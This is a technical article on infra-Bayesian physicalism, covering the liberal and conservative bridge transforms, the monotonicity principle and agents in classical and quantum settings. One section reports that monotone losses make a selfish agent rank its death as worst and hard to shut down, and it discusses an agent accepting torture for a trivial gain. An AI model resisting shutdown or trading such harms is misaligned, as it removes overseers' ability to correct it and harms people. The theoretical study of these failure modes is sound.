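| How the coin enters | Can the program run only when the coin shows tails? | Can the coin be certain to show heads? |
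|---|---|---|
| After the transform, with fair odds | no | no |
| Before the transform, with fair odds | yes | no |
| After the transform, without odds | yes | yes |

The first "yes" in the middle row can be checked by putting weight 0.5 on (0, {0, 1}, heads) and 0.5 on (0, {0}, tails). "Always 1" deletes the weight on tails and leaves 0.5 on output 1 with heads, which the fair odds allow.

Kosoy and Appel prove the proposition by showing that each belief in the table lies inside the one below it. The first lies inside the second because the coin's odds don't depend on y, so a reassignment can't change them. The second lies inside the third by Proposition 2.10, since merging heads and tails must give a member of the coarse transform. The first and third beliefs differ only about the coin, so the second must agree with both about y and α.

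### Why the transform can't rule out a program

Changing the level of detail changes which manifest sets are possible, so it is useful to order them. Kosoy and Appel place the triple (y, α, x) below (y, α′, x) if α is a subset of α′. Triples with different outputs or different physical states are not comparable. With the programs p and q from the calculator example and y = 10, the lowest manifest set is {10}, where both programs are realized. The highest is Γ, where neither is. The sets {10, 11}, where only p is realized, and {10, 00}, where only q is realized, lie between them and are not comparable with each other.

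The order extends to contributions. We write η ⪯ θ if η(f) ≤ θ(f) for every non-negative function f that never decreases as we move up the order. Propositions 2.2 and 2.3 show that this holds exactly when we can move η's weight upward until it fits under θ, or equivalently when we can move θ's weight downward until it covers η.

| Contribution, with output 0 | Weight on {0} | Weight on {0, 1} |
|---|---|---|
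| θ | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| η | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Moving 0.4 of θ's weight from {0, 1} to {0} gives η. So θ(f) − η(f) = 0.4 (f({0, 1}) − f({0})), which can't be negative if f never decreases as its input set grows.

In this example, the recipe for moving the weight is obvious. Kosoy's proof finds one in general by treating weight as water. A source feeds each point through a pipe whose capacity is η's weight there. Pipes of unlimited capacity lead from each point to itself and to every point above it, and each point drains through a pipe whose capacity is θ's weight there. If the pipes from the source can all run full, the flow through the middle pipes shows how to move the weight. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, they can all run full unless some set of points contains everything above its members and has more weight under η than under θ. The function that is 1 on such a set and 0 elsewhere never decreases,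 so no such set exists when η ⪯ θ.

By Proposition 2.4, if θ belongs to Br(Θ) and η ⪯ θ, then η also belongs to Br(Θ). We can get from θ to η by shrinking manifest sets, always keeping y in them, and removing weight. Under any reassignment s, the weight on (y, α, x) survives the deletion only if s(y) is in α, so shrinking α may delete more weight but never restores any. The weight that survives still lands on (s(y), x). The result is therefore smaller or unchanged, so it stays in Θ, which contains every contribution smaller than one of its members.

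The 2021 transform can never rule out that a program is running, because downward closure lets any manifest set shrink all the way to {y}. It therefore supports only the hedged version of the test that Kosoy described to Filan, in which nobody can be sure that a program is running if its output makes no difference to the physical world.

Kosoy and Appel's reason is that a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further programs, just as opening the warm box reveals a display. Proposition 2.10 requires the transform to allow for such features. We can make any joint belief more detailed by attaching to each physical state a tiny record of all the programs' outputs. Each detailed state is then compatible with only one computational universe y, so every manifest set is {y}. Merging the states that differ only in the record gives back the original belief, so by Proposition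 2.10 the transform of the original belief must allow α = {y} everywhere.

The drawback is that a hypothesis can't encode the claim that its description is complete. An agent may have good reasons to think that a stone contains no hidden computer, but no choice of Φ and Θ expresses this. The conservative transform of 2025 can rule programs out, but *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that Proposition 2.9 fails for this transform.

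### Losses that the transform can't tell apart

Any manifest set may be smaller than it appears, so some differences between loss functions have no effect. Proposition 3.1 identifies these differences for any finite ordered set, and an example with three manifest sets shows how it works. Suppose that a belief allows only {10}, {10, 11} and Γ, puts a weight of at most 0.7 on Γ, and is closed under moving weight from larger sets to smaller ones. The agent's loss f is lowest when only p runs. The function f_max gives each set the largest loss that f gives to it or any smaller set.

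| Manifest set | Programs realized | f | f_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| {10} | p and q | 5 | 5 |
| {10, 11} | p | 2 | 5 |
| Γ | none | 8 | 8 |

The worst case under f puts weight 0.7 on Γ and 0.3 on {10}, which gives 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. The worst case under f_max is also 7.1. The loss of 2 doesn't affect the worst case, because any weight on {10, 11} could move down to {10}, where the loss is 5. The general proof also moves weight down. We start with the contribution that is worst for f_max and move the weight at each point to the place below it where f is largest. The belief contains the result, so the worst case under f is at least as bad as under f_max. It can't be worse, because f never exceeds f_max.

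Suppose another agent would prefer nothing to run, with losses of 5, 2 and 1 from top to bottom of the table. Then f_max is 5 everywhere, so this agent expects the same loss from every full belief of this kind, and its preference for an empty world can't guide any choice between them.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that we might as well require the loss never to fall when fewer facts are manifest and the programs' outputs are held fixed. They call this the monotonicity principle. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that has no memory and cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Its loss must be highest if the universe runs neither experience and lowest if it runs both. The agent may rank seeing only red and seeing only green however it likes.

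Roughly, more computation is never worse. The destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and creating another world with no causal connection to this one can never do harm. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel count this as a reason to expect that such an agent would be hard to shut down. The theory also conflicts with human preferences, since people can easily imagine lives, and whole worlds, that are worse than nothing. Kosoy has called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

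*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* illustrates the objection with an agent choosing whether to create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. Suppose the loss is 10 if the program for the victim's experience runs, plus 1 if the program for the child's enjoyment doesn't.

| Choice | Loss if the description is complete | Worst case under the transform |
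|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1 | 11 |
| Accept | 10 | 10 |

If the agent declines, the transform leaves open whether something too small to appear in the description already runs the victim's experience. In the worst case it does, and the child's enjoyment doesn't run. If the agent accepts, the victim's experience certainly runs, but the worst case already included that harm, and the child gets the ice cream, so the agent accepts.

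The article's own version assumes that the badness of torturing copies of a person grows more slowly than their number. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, even the insides of quarks, so it assumes countless copies are already being tortured there, and one more hardly matters. The article concludes that this is a problem with infra-Bayesianism in general, not just with physicalism. A reply beneath it, evidently by Kosoy, objects that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes this assumption because of how it affects beliefs when the world is described in more detail. The reply conjectures that this effect matters for learning, but says nobody knows whether it is necessary.

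The reply is right about where the problem comes from. The definition of an ultracontribution does not require closure under shrinking α. An agent could leave the outputs open and still believe that the largest manifest set is the true one, and it would then decline the offer. The monotonicity principle is therefore only as well supported as the requirement that Proposition 2.10 hold.

Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses in 2021, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists because their ancestors had no need to be. On this view, human preferences require a separate theory. The second is that something is wrong with the formalism. One simple repair is to keep only the largest manifest sets, but they expected this to invalidate Propositions 2.9 and 2.10 and so remove some of the agent's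 ability to learn. The third is that no agent has died before, so an agent with an open mind gives some probability to an afterlife and ranks death above the worst outcome. A preference for death over great suffering would then reflect a belief about what follows death. The last is to accept the principle and its odd consequences.

In a later discussion, Kosoy added that the accessible universe can run only a finite number of computations. Every computation the agent doesn't value then takes the place of one it does value, so the agent avoids many bad computations without giving them a negative value. This helps if the agent has something better to do with the resources, but not in the ice cream example, where the agent can have the good outcome only together with the bad one.

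Kosoy and Appel also considered an AI that learns its user's loss function and minimizes the monotone version of it. They argued that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to the best possible for the user, with two exceptions. The first is a choice between destroying everything and an even worse future, which would arise only if something had already gone badly wrong. The second is an AI that creates several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. An AI trying to satisfy several users might have a reason to do this, since it could give each of them their own world. Alice's world might then contain things that Bob considers atrocities, and the AI would underestimate how bad this is for him. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* strongly rejects this kind of reassurance. Kosoy and Appel themselves call for more careful analysis, since they could easily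 have overlooked some failures.

### Applying the transform twice

The transform produces a belief about program outputs and manifest sets, and a manifest set records everything that the physical world fixes about the programs. We should therefore learn nothing new by applying the transform again with the manifest set as the physical state, and Proposition 2.8 confirms this.

For the warm box, the first transform allows the pairs (0, {0}), (0, {0, 1}), (1, {1}) and (1, {0, 1}), where we leave the state "warm box" out of the notation. We now treat the sets {0}, {1} and {0, 1} as three physical states.

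| Old manifest set, used as the physical state | Compatible outputs | Largest new manifest set |
|---|---|---|
| {0} | 0 | {0} |
| {1} | 1 | {1} |
| {0, 1} | 0 and 1 | {0, 1} |

In each row, the largest new manifest set is the same as the old one. The new set can also be smaller, as downward closure requires. If we drop the old sets from the result, we get exactly the belief we started with.

This works for any joint belief. A new manifest set can't be larger than the old set β, because β is compatible only with the universes in β. The two sets can be equal. To check this, we copy β into the new position and try a reassignment. The closure property from the proof of Proposition 2.7 implies that the reassignment turns a member of Br(Θ) into another member of Br(Θ), so the copied version passes the tests.

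A reader of the article asked what Φ contributes, given that the agent drops the physical states before evaluating its losses. Kosoy answered that a prior over Γ alone wouldn't be enough, because the agent's losses and counterfactuals depend on manifest sets. But because of Proposition 2.8, a simplicity prior directly over beliefs about y and α might be about as good, if it included only beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged. The theory might then not need Φ, though it would still need the transform to determine which beliefs qualify.

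For one program, the condition excludes some beliefs that look reasonable at first.

| Belief about y and α | Result of the transform | Unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| The output is 0, and α = {0, 1} | The output is 0, and α = {0} | no |
| The output is open, and α = {0, 1} | The output is open, and α is any set that contains it | no |
| The output is open, and α is any set that contains it | The same | yes |

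The belief in the first row specifies the output of a program that nothing runs. Under the belief in the second row, nothing runs the program, which the 2021 transform doesn't allow. Proposition 1 of *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* states a weaker condition, which requires only that the transform's result include every member of the belief with its manifest set copied. The second belief meets this condition, but the first does not.

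Kosoy left open whether to drop Φ. She suggested that the right prior might come from transforming simple hypotheses about physics, and that specifying it might require Φ. The laws that govern the warm box may be short when written in terms of particles or temperatures, but very long when written as a list of which sets of program outputs the box fails to distinguish. An agent that favors short descriptions would then learn the laws much more easily with Φ.

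## A world with one state, and the conservative bridge transform

If an agent believes that a stone contains no hidden computer, the bridge transform should be able to represent that belief. The simplest test is a world with one physical state and one program, which outputs 1 or 2. The agent does not know which, so Θ is total uncertainty over the two pairs of output and state. The 2021 transform allows every manifest set that contains the output. In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a second definition in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. He calls the 2021 version the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform, or CBr.

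| Output | Manifest set | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | allowed | excluded |
| 1 | {1, 2} | allowed | allowed |
| 2 | {2} | allowed | excluded |
| 2 | {1, 2} | allowed | allowed |

Under the conservative transform, "realized" has ultraprobability 0, so the agent is certain that nothing in this world runs the program. It still knows nothing about the program's output.

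### Which beliefs about manifest sets make sense

Ogren first defines the acceptable beliefs about outputs and manifest sets, called computationalist hypotheses. Each is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions.

- It has weight only on pairs in which y is a member of α.
- For every reassignment s, replacing y with s(y) and deleting the weight where s(y) is not in α turns each member of the belief into another member.

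The second condition prevents an agent from being sure of an output that nothing physical determines. Suppose a belief contains certainty that the output is 1 and α is {1, 2}. The reassignment "always 2" turns this into certainty that the output is 2, with the same α, so the belief must contain that as well. If α is {1}, the same reassignment deletes all the weight, so the condition requires nothing more.

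Assigning odds to the outputs fails for the same reason. If a belief puts weight 0.5 on each output with α = {1, 2}, "always 1" moves all the weight to output 1, and "always 2" moves it all to output 2. The belief must therefore contain certainty of output 1, certainty of output 2, and every mixture of the two. So an agent that is sure a program isn't running must be totally uncertain about its output.

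The condition is simpler for beliefs that only divide pairs into possible and impossible ones. If a manifest set is possible with one of its members as the correct universe, it must be possible with each of them. Such a belief amounts to a list of allowed manifest sets. For a program that can output 0 or 1, there are seven non-empty lists.

| Allowed manifest sets | What the agent believes | Can the liberal transform return it? |
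|---|---|---|
| {0} | the program runs and outputs 0 | yes |
| {1} | the program runs and outputs 1 | yes |
| {0} and {1} | the program runs | yes |
| all three | nothing about the program | yes |
| {0, 1} | the program doesn't run | no |
| {0, 1} and {0} | if the program runs, it outputs 0 | no |
| {0, 1} and {1} | if the program runs, it outputs 1 | no |

No list can express the belief that the program runs exactly when its output is 0. That belief would need the pairs (0, {0}) and (1, {0, 1}) without (0, {0, 1}), but "always 0" turns the second pair into the third. The physical reason is that the absence of a mark can also record the output. If a machine prints a mark when the output is 0 and otherwise leaves its tape blank, the blank tape is compatible only with output 1, so the program runs either way.

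Proposition 4 is the general version. It is also the reason that the machine that runs u before deciding whether to run v must realize u. Let A be any set of computational universes, and suppose that the manifest set always determines whether y is in A. Then each manifest set lies entirely inside A or entirely outside it.

A similar argument shows that if a belief gives weight only to universes in which P and Q have the same output, then either both programs run or neither does. Any member of α could be the correct universe, so P and Q agree in every member, and P's output is constant across α exactly when Q's is.

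### Building the conservative transform

Ogren's Definition 5 starts from the liberal transform and uses the order in which a larger manifest set is higher.

1. Keep only the maximal members of Br(Θ). A member is maximal if we can't add weight to it, or move its weight to larger manifest sets, without leaving Br(Θ).
2. Apply every reassignment to these members, deleting weight where the new y is not in α, and collect the results.
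3. Add all mixtures and limits of what we have collected.
4. Add every smaller contribution.

For a belief without probabilities, the four steps reduce to a short rule. Let Q(x) again be the set of universes compatible with the physical state x. The liberal transform allows a triple (y, α, x) when y ∈ α and α ⊆ Q(x). The conservative transform allows it when

y ∈ α and α = Q(x).

Any weight on a smaller set can move up to Q(x), so each maximal member has total weight 1, all on triples with α = Q(x). A reassignment does not change α, so it can only move weight among these triples or delete it.

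We can apply the rule to the lamp that lights exactly when u and v both output 1.

| Lamp | Compatible universes | Triples under the liberal transform | Triples under the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark | 00, 01, 10 | 12 | 3 |

Both transforms realize u and v when the lamp is lit. When it is dark, the conservative transform allows only α = {00, 01, 10}, so neither program is realized. The event "the lamp is dark and u is realized" has ultraprobability 1 under the liberal transform and 0 under the conservative one.

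In this example, step 4 would add everything that step 2 produces. Step 2 does matter if a fair coin lies on the stone and the agent considers three patterns possible: the output is always 0, the output is always 1, or the output is 0 with tails and 1 with heads. The agent excludes the opposite pattern, 1 with tails and 0 with heads. One maximal member of the liberal transform follows the third pattern, with α = {0, 1} on tails and α = {1} on heads. The set on heads can't grow to {0, 1}, because swapping the outputs would then produce the excluded pattern.

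"Always 1" turns this member into a contribution with output 1 on both sides of the coin and the same two manifest sets. The new contribution isn't maximal. Both sides have the same output, so no reassignment can produce the excluded pattern, and the set on heads could be larger. Step 1 therefore leaves out a contribution that the second condition on computationalist hypotheses requires, and step 2 adds it.

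By Proposition 2, the result is always a computationalist hypothesis once we forget the physical state. If we reassign a contribution from step 2 again, we get the result of the combined reassignment, minus any weight deleted on the way, and step 4 includes it. The same argument extends to mixtures, limits and smaller contributions, because reassigning and deleting are linear, continuous and order-preserving.

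### From a bound to an exact probability

The noisy lamp is dark with probability 0.7 if the output is 0 and 0.4 if it is 1. Under the liberal transform, a full distribution can assign "realized" any probability from 0.3 to 1, but under the conservative transform it must assign exactly 0.3.

To see why, suppose a full distribution in Br(Θ) gives output 0 a total weight of λ. The constant reassignments limit the part of this weight with α = {0, 1} to 0.4λ with the lamp dark and 0.3λ with it lit. For output 1, the limits are 0.4(1 − λ) and 0.3(1 − λ). The four limits sum to 0.7 for every λ. A distribution that is below any of these limits isn't maximal, because some of its weight could move up to {0, 1}.

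So the conservative transform gives the same figure as Kosoy's informal account to Filan, where the overlap was the probability that the program doesn't run. It in effect assumes that the lamp ignores the program as often as the odds permit. This excludes other possibilities that the odds allow, such as the lamp's hidden responses to the two outputs being independent, in which case they would differ with probability 0.54. Kosoy describes the idea as postulating that a program doesn't run unless the joint belief contains a reason why it must.

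The conservative transform doesn't change the result for a Bayesian, whose belief contains a single distribution and everything smaller. The liberal transform of such a belief has one full distribution, in which every program runs. Nothing in Br(Θ) lies above it, so step 1 keeps it, and a stone with fair odds on the output still counts as running the program. If the agent instead believes that the probability of output 1 lies between a and b, each full distribution in the conservative transform assigns "unrealized" a probability of exactly b − a, whereas the liberal transform allowed anything up to b − a.

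### Why every computationalist hypothesis can now arise

By Proposition 1, a belief about pairs (y, α), with y always in α, is a computationalist hypothesis exactly when its liberal transform, with α as the physical state, contains each member of the belief with its manifest set copied. This is because, for a copied set, the test in the liberal transform deletes the same weight as the second condition.

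Proposition 3 states that the conservative transform leaves every computationalist hypothesis unchanged. Let Θ be such a hypothesis, and write β for the old manifest set, now used as the physical state. A new manifest set can't have members outside β, since only the universes in β are compatible with β. If it were smaller than β, we could enlarge it to β, because Proposition 1 shows that the copies are allowed. In every maximal member, the new set therefore equals the old one.

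This settles one direction, because forgetting β in a maximal member gives a member of Θ, and reassigning keeps it in Θ by the second condition. For the other direction, we take a member of Θ to which we can't add any weight and copy its manifest sets. Any maximal member above the copy would also have equal old and new sets, so it could differ only by having more weight, which is impossible. The copy is therefore maximal and survives step 1. Step 4 adds the smaller members, so we recover all of Θ.

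It follows that every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative transform of some joint belief, since we can use the hypothesis itself as the input. With Proposition 2, this means the possible results are exactly the computationalist hypotheses. They include the three lists that the liberal transform couldn't return, such as "the program doesn't run".

In the 2021 theory, a selfish agent with several copies had to care about its best-off copy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that many other loss functions are now possible, so such an agent could, for example, care about its worst-off copy instead.

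### Learning more can contradict the earlier answer

Ogren's counterexample to Proposition 2.9 uses the one-state world. Suppose the agent narrows its total uncertainty to certainty that the output is 1.

| Joint belief | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Output open | any set containing the output | {1, 2} |
| Output is 1 | {1} | {1} |

The second joint belief is contained in the first, and the liberal answers nest in the same way, but the conservative answers don't. Before the change, "realized" had ultraprobability 0, and afterwards the program certainly runs, although the physical state has not changed.

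The sealed computer with a display shows that Proposition 2.10 also fails. The conservative transform makes it certain that the program isn't running if the only physical state is "warm box", and certain that it is running if the states include the displayed digit. Under the liberal transform, these two descriptions are compatible, and the second only adds detail. Under the conservative transform, they contradict each other, because choosing a coarse Φ now amounts to denying that finer detail depends on any program.

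The inclusion for mixtures also fails. An example is the even mixture of two hypotheses, one in which the record copies the output and one in which it reverses the output. Under either hypothesis, the program is realized even when the output is 0. The conservative transform of the mixture excludes the contribution in which the output is always 0, the program is always realized and the record is 0 half the time. This contribution isn't maximal, because α can be enlarged to {0, 1}.

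Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), expected the move to maximal members to damage learning, but did not specify how. I have found no proof either way. As of May 2026, Kosoy's list of posts has two research papers dated after Ogren's article, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and *Ambiguous Online Learning*, and both concern learning theory, not physicalism. Ogren calls the missing link to learning theory the biggest hole in the theory. He wants regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start.

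Kosoy still thinks the old restriction reflects something true about learning, namely that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. The offer of an ice cream for a child in exchange for a century of torture illustrates this. Suppose the agent gives probability h to a hypothesis on which the victim's experience already runs somewhere undetectable, and the rest to one on which nothing is hidden. Declining has an expected loss of 1 + 10h and accepting a loss of 10, so the agent declines unless h exceeds 0.9. This is an improvement on the liberal agent, which accepts for every h. But the two hypotheses predict the same observations, so evidence can't change h, and any regret from a wrong h never shrinks.

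Kosoy has also sketched a criterion for learning that avoids the jump in Ogren's counterexample. The agent learns about mathematics by running experiments on a computer it trusts, but it keeps a fixed prior about physics because some physical experiments can't be undone. The prior assigns a belief about manifest sets to each computational universe, and a coherence condition restricts what the agent can believe about mathematics. If the prior gives α = {1, 2} whatever the output is, the belief "the output is 1" is incoherent. The smallest coherent belief that contains it is total uncertainty, so the agent never reaches the narrower belief that caused the jump. The sketch doesn't include a proof of any bound.

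### Is either definition the right one?

Both transforms satisfy three requirements. They give weight only to triples in which y is in α, reassigning and deleting turn their members into other members, and forgetting α gives back Θ. The liberal transform is the largest belief that meets these requirements. Let S be any other belief that meets them. Every reassigned version of a member of S is also in S, so forgetting α in that version gives a member of Θ. This is the reassignment condition for Br(Θ), so every member of S is also in Br(Θ).

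The liberal transform is thus the weakest of the candidates, but the three requirements allow many others. For a stone and a one-bit program with an open output, five of the seven lists satisfy them. One of the five contains only {0} and {1}, which means that the stone certainly runs the program. The conservative transform selects the list that contains only {0, 1}. Ogren poses the open problem of finding a theorem that singles out one transform. Such a theorem would need a further axiom to separate these five lists.

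Some natural axioms conflict. The argument about attaching tiny records to physical states shows that no transform can satisfy Proposition 2.10, realize every program whose output is fully recorded, and still rule out a program in some other world. Choosing axioms therefore requires deciding whether a coarse description leaves room for hidden computation, the question on which the two definitions differ.

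Kosoy would give even a successful theorem limited weight. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she treats the theorems that derive expected utility from a few assumptions about rational choice as evidence rather than watertight proof, and gives more weight to the body of useful theory that expected utility supports. By that standard, the liberal transform currently has the stronger case. For instance, the work on quantum measurement uses Proposition 2.10 to relate the beliefs it gets from larger and larger sets of observables, and the conservative transform would need a different construction.

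The doubt about allowing every reassignment applies to both definitions, since the conservative transform starts from the liberal one. According to *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the doubt arises because a computational universe is normally a list of outputs, one for each program, and an arbitrary function from Γ to Γ can make one program's output depend on another's. The article's results mainly need reassignments that can take any universe to any other, so they might still hold under a narrower definition.

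The choice changes some answers. In the world without a notebook, where u is open and v has fair odds whatever u outputs, the liberal transform gives "u is unrealized" an ultraprobability of 2/3. This drops to 0.5 once we fill in v's output, because that fixes u's output in manifest sets such as {00, 11}. If we allow only the 16 reassignments that change u's output and v's output separately, both figures rise to 1. The contribution with weight 0.5 on y = 00 with α = {00, 10}, and 0.5 on y = 01 with α = {01, 11}, then passes every test, because each of the 16 either deletes weight or leaves v's output unchanged, and u gets the same output in both halves. This seems the better answer, since the odds of v's output give the agent no information about whether the world runs u.

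However, the narrower definition depends on how we divide computations into programs. If we treat u and v as a single program with four outputs, all 256 reassignments are allowed again, and the figures return to 2/3 and 0.5. The second part of Proposition 2.14, which lets us delete universes that a fact excludes, can also fail. If the fact is that u and v have equal outputs, only 00 and 11 remain, and changing u and v separately can lead out of that set. The original definition avoids both problems because it treats Γ as a bare set.

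For infinitely many programs, Kosoy has proposed a structure on Γ that allows only functions in which each new output depends on finitely many old ones and each old output affects finitely many new ones. With a finite list of programs, every function meets these conditions, so the proposal doesn't remove the doubt.

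## An agent in a classical and in a quantum environment

Kosoy and Appel built the transform for an agent that searches the world for its own code, but the programs so far have all been arithmetic. We can add the agent's code to the list of programs. We start with the traditional picture, in which an agent and its environment are separate, because there we know what the transform should return. The computations that run should be the agent's responses to what actually happens to it.

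### Thirty-two policies and eight records

Suppose an agent presses a left or a right button, sees a lamp turn red or green, and then presses a button again. Its code takes a history and returns a button, so each history in which it has to choose gives one program. The five such histories are the empty history at the start and the four combinations of a first button and a color. A computational universe assigns a button to each of the five, so it is a complete policy, and Γ has 2⁵ = 32 members.

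There are eight physical states, each a complete record such as "left, red, right". A record is compatible with a policy if an agent with that policy would have made both presses in the record. Each record fixes two of a policy's five responses and leaves three open, so it is compatible with 2³ = 8 policies. Each policy is compatible with two records, one for each color.

The agent knows that the lamp turns red with probability 0.9 after the left button and 0.2 after the right one, and it is totally uncertain about its own policy. Proposition 4.1 then gives the transform exactly. Choose a policy in any way, let the lamp's odds determine the record x, and set

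α = the set of all policies compatible with x.

Br(Θ) consists of the contributions we can get this way, together with everything below them in the order by manifest sets. For "left, red, right", the largest manifest set has eight members. All eight press left at the start and right after "left, red", which are the histories that occurred, so the programs that compute these two responses are realized. The responses to "left, green", "right, red" and "right, green" vary across the eight, so the record doesn't require the programs that compute them to run, and they aren't realized.

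Half of the proof is done, since every member of α must be compatible with the physical state. It remains to show that all eight policies can be in α together. Kosoy and Appel fix a policy, give its records their usual probabilities, attach to each record the full set of policies compatible with it, and check that the result passes the test for every reassignment. The table shows this test for the policy "left first, then right if red and left if green" when a reassignment replaces it with "always left".

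| Record | Odds under the original policy | Weight left after the reassignment | Odds under "always left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, red, left | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| left, red, right | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| left, green, left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weight on "left, red, right" disappears because "always left" isn't in that record's manifest set. The weight on "left, green, left" survives and equals what Θ allows. Any surviving record is compatible with both policies. In a given environment it has the same odds under both, because the lamp depends on the buttons the agent pressed and not on what it would have done otherwise. So the remaining weight never exceeds the new policy's odds. With the noisy record, one reading could have different odds under different outputs, so only the overlap counted. The argument treats one environment at a time, so it still works when the agent has Knightian uncertainty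 about which of several environments it is in.

The proof fails if the environment can react to responses that the agent never makes. Suppose that after the agent presses left, a machine runs the agent's code on the history "left, green" and turns the lamp red exactly if the code returns "right". "Left, red, right" is now compatible only with the four policies that also press right after "left, green". The response to green is realized although the agent never sees a green lamp. That seems correct, since the machine did run the code on that history, but it also means that a selfish agent can incur the loss assigned to a situation that the ordinary account treats as hypothetical. Kosoy and Appel expect that a less selfish loss function could avoid this, but they leave the question open.

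### Other programs alongside the agent

An agent with access to a computer also has beliefs about programs that have nothing to do with its own code. Let Z be the set of possible outputs of these other programs, and let z be their actual outputs. The lamp's odds may now depend on z, but the agent's policy remains open whatever z is. For a record x, let Q(x) be the set of policies compatible with it. Proposition 4.4 places the transform between two beliefs:

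(Θ with α = {z} × Q(x))↓ ⊆ Br(Θ) ⊆ (Θ with α = Z × Q(x))↓,

where the arrow adds everything lower in the order by manifest sets. In the left-hand belief, the physical world fixes the outputs of all the other programs. In the right-hand one, it may fix none of them. With a single one-bit program p, the manifest sets for "left, red, right" have at most 8 members on the left and 16 on the right.

Suppose the agent knows nothing about p's output. If the lamp's color shows that output, the transform equals the left-hand belief. If the lamp has its usual odds whatever p outputs, the transform equals the right-hand one. Both bounds contain the same set Q(x), so a record fixes the same responses of the agent under either one, and only the status of the other programs can differ. The independence assumption matters because, if the computer can run the agent's code, the agent should expect to experience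 those runs, as with the machine that controls the lamp.

To compare policies, the agent also needs a loss. Kosoy and Appel give a selfish agent the loss of its best-off copy and assume the worst about how an unfinished life continues. When they suppose that the agent follows a policy, they require this only on histories whose earlier steps really ran. Otherwise the agent would be responsible for copies with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. By Corollary 4.3, the worst-case loss of a policy under the transform equals its ordinary expected loss in the environment, provided that everything the computer shows the agent about its own code is true.

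### A quantum agent with a memory tape

Quantum mechanics is a harder case because it doesn't give a probability distribution over complete physical states. For a given measurement, it assigns each possible result a number called an amplitude, and the probability of that result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude (the Born rule). We can measure the same system in different ways, but many pairs of measurements can't be made together, and the theory gives no joint probabilities for those pairs.

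Physicists disagree about what happens in a measurement. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the state collapses to the result the observer finds. In the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses, and each result occurs in a separate branch with its own copy of the observer.

The model in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has no collapse. The agent consists of a policy and a memory tape that starts blank. At each time step, the state splits into one component for each possible observation. In each component, the tape records the observation and the action that the policy prescribes, and the action then changes the environment by a fixed rule. Every step is unitary, so it is reversible and keeps the total probability at 1.

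In the smallest interesting case, the environment is a qubit, which gives 0 or 1 when observed, here with equal amplitudes. The agent observes the qubit once and then takes action a or b, neither of which affects the qubit. We write a policy as its response to 0 followed by its response to 1, and a record as the observation followed by the action. The table shows the amplitudes of the four records after one step.

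| Policy | 0a | 0b | 1a | 1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/√2 | 0 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| ab | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 |
| ba | 0 | 1/√2 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 1/√2 | 0 | 1/√2 |

The joint belief Θ is over Γ, the set of policies, and Φ, the set of physical states. The agent is totally uncertain about its policy. A physical state lists a result for every measurement that anybody could make, at any time step, on the whole system of agent and environment. For each policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities for each measurement separately, and Θ contains every joint distribution with those probabilities. The agent therefore assumes nothing about how the results of different measurements are correlated, which is a natural way to represent a theory that has no joint probabilities for them.

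Since there are infinitely many measurements, the definition of the transform for finite sets doesn't apply directly. Instead, we take a finite set of measurements, apply the transform, and drop the physical states, which leaves a belief about policies and manifest sets. Adding measurements to the set makes the description more detailed, so by Proposition 2.10 the belief can only become narrower. The final belief is the intersection of the beliefs for all finite sets, so any bound we derive from a single measurement also holds for it.

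### Is there a copy that saw 0?

A copy of the agent that saw 0 exists, or is instantiated, if the agent's response to 0 is realized. For the policy aa, this means that α contains only policies that respond to 0 with a, so α ⊆ {aa, ab}.

The ultraprobability that the copy exists is always 1, because the 2021 transform never rules out that a program is running. The ultraprobability that the copy doesn't exist is informative, because a low value means that the copy probably exists.

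Suppose first that we measure only the tape. All policies compatible with a record give it the same probability, so Proposition 4.1 applies. Under the policy aa, the records 0a and 1a each have probability 1/2. If the record is 0a, the largest manifest set is {aa, ab}, so the copy that saw 0 exists. If the record is 1a, the largest manifest set is {aa, ba}, so the copy that saw 0 may not exist. The ultraprobability that it doesn't exist is 1/2, the same as the Copenhagen probability that the agent doesn't see 0. If the two interpretations always agreed like this, the quantum agent would be much like the one with the buttons.

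But the physical state also contains measurements that mix the records. One is a yes-or-no measurement in the direction (3, −1, 1, 1)/√12, whose components correspond to 0a, 0b, 1a and 1b, in that order. To find the probability of "yes", we multiply each component by the amplitude of its record, add the products, and square the sum. For aa, the probability is ((3 + 1)/√24)² = 2/3. For ba, it is ((−1 + 1)/√24)² = 0.

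| Result | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

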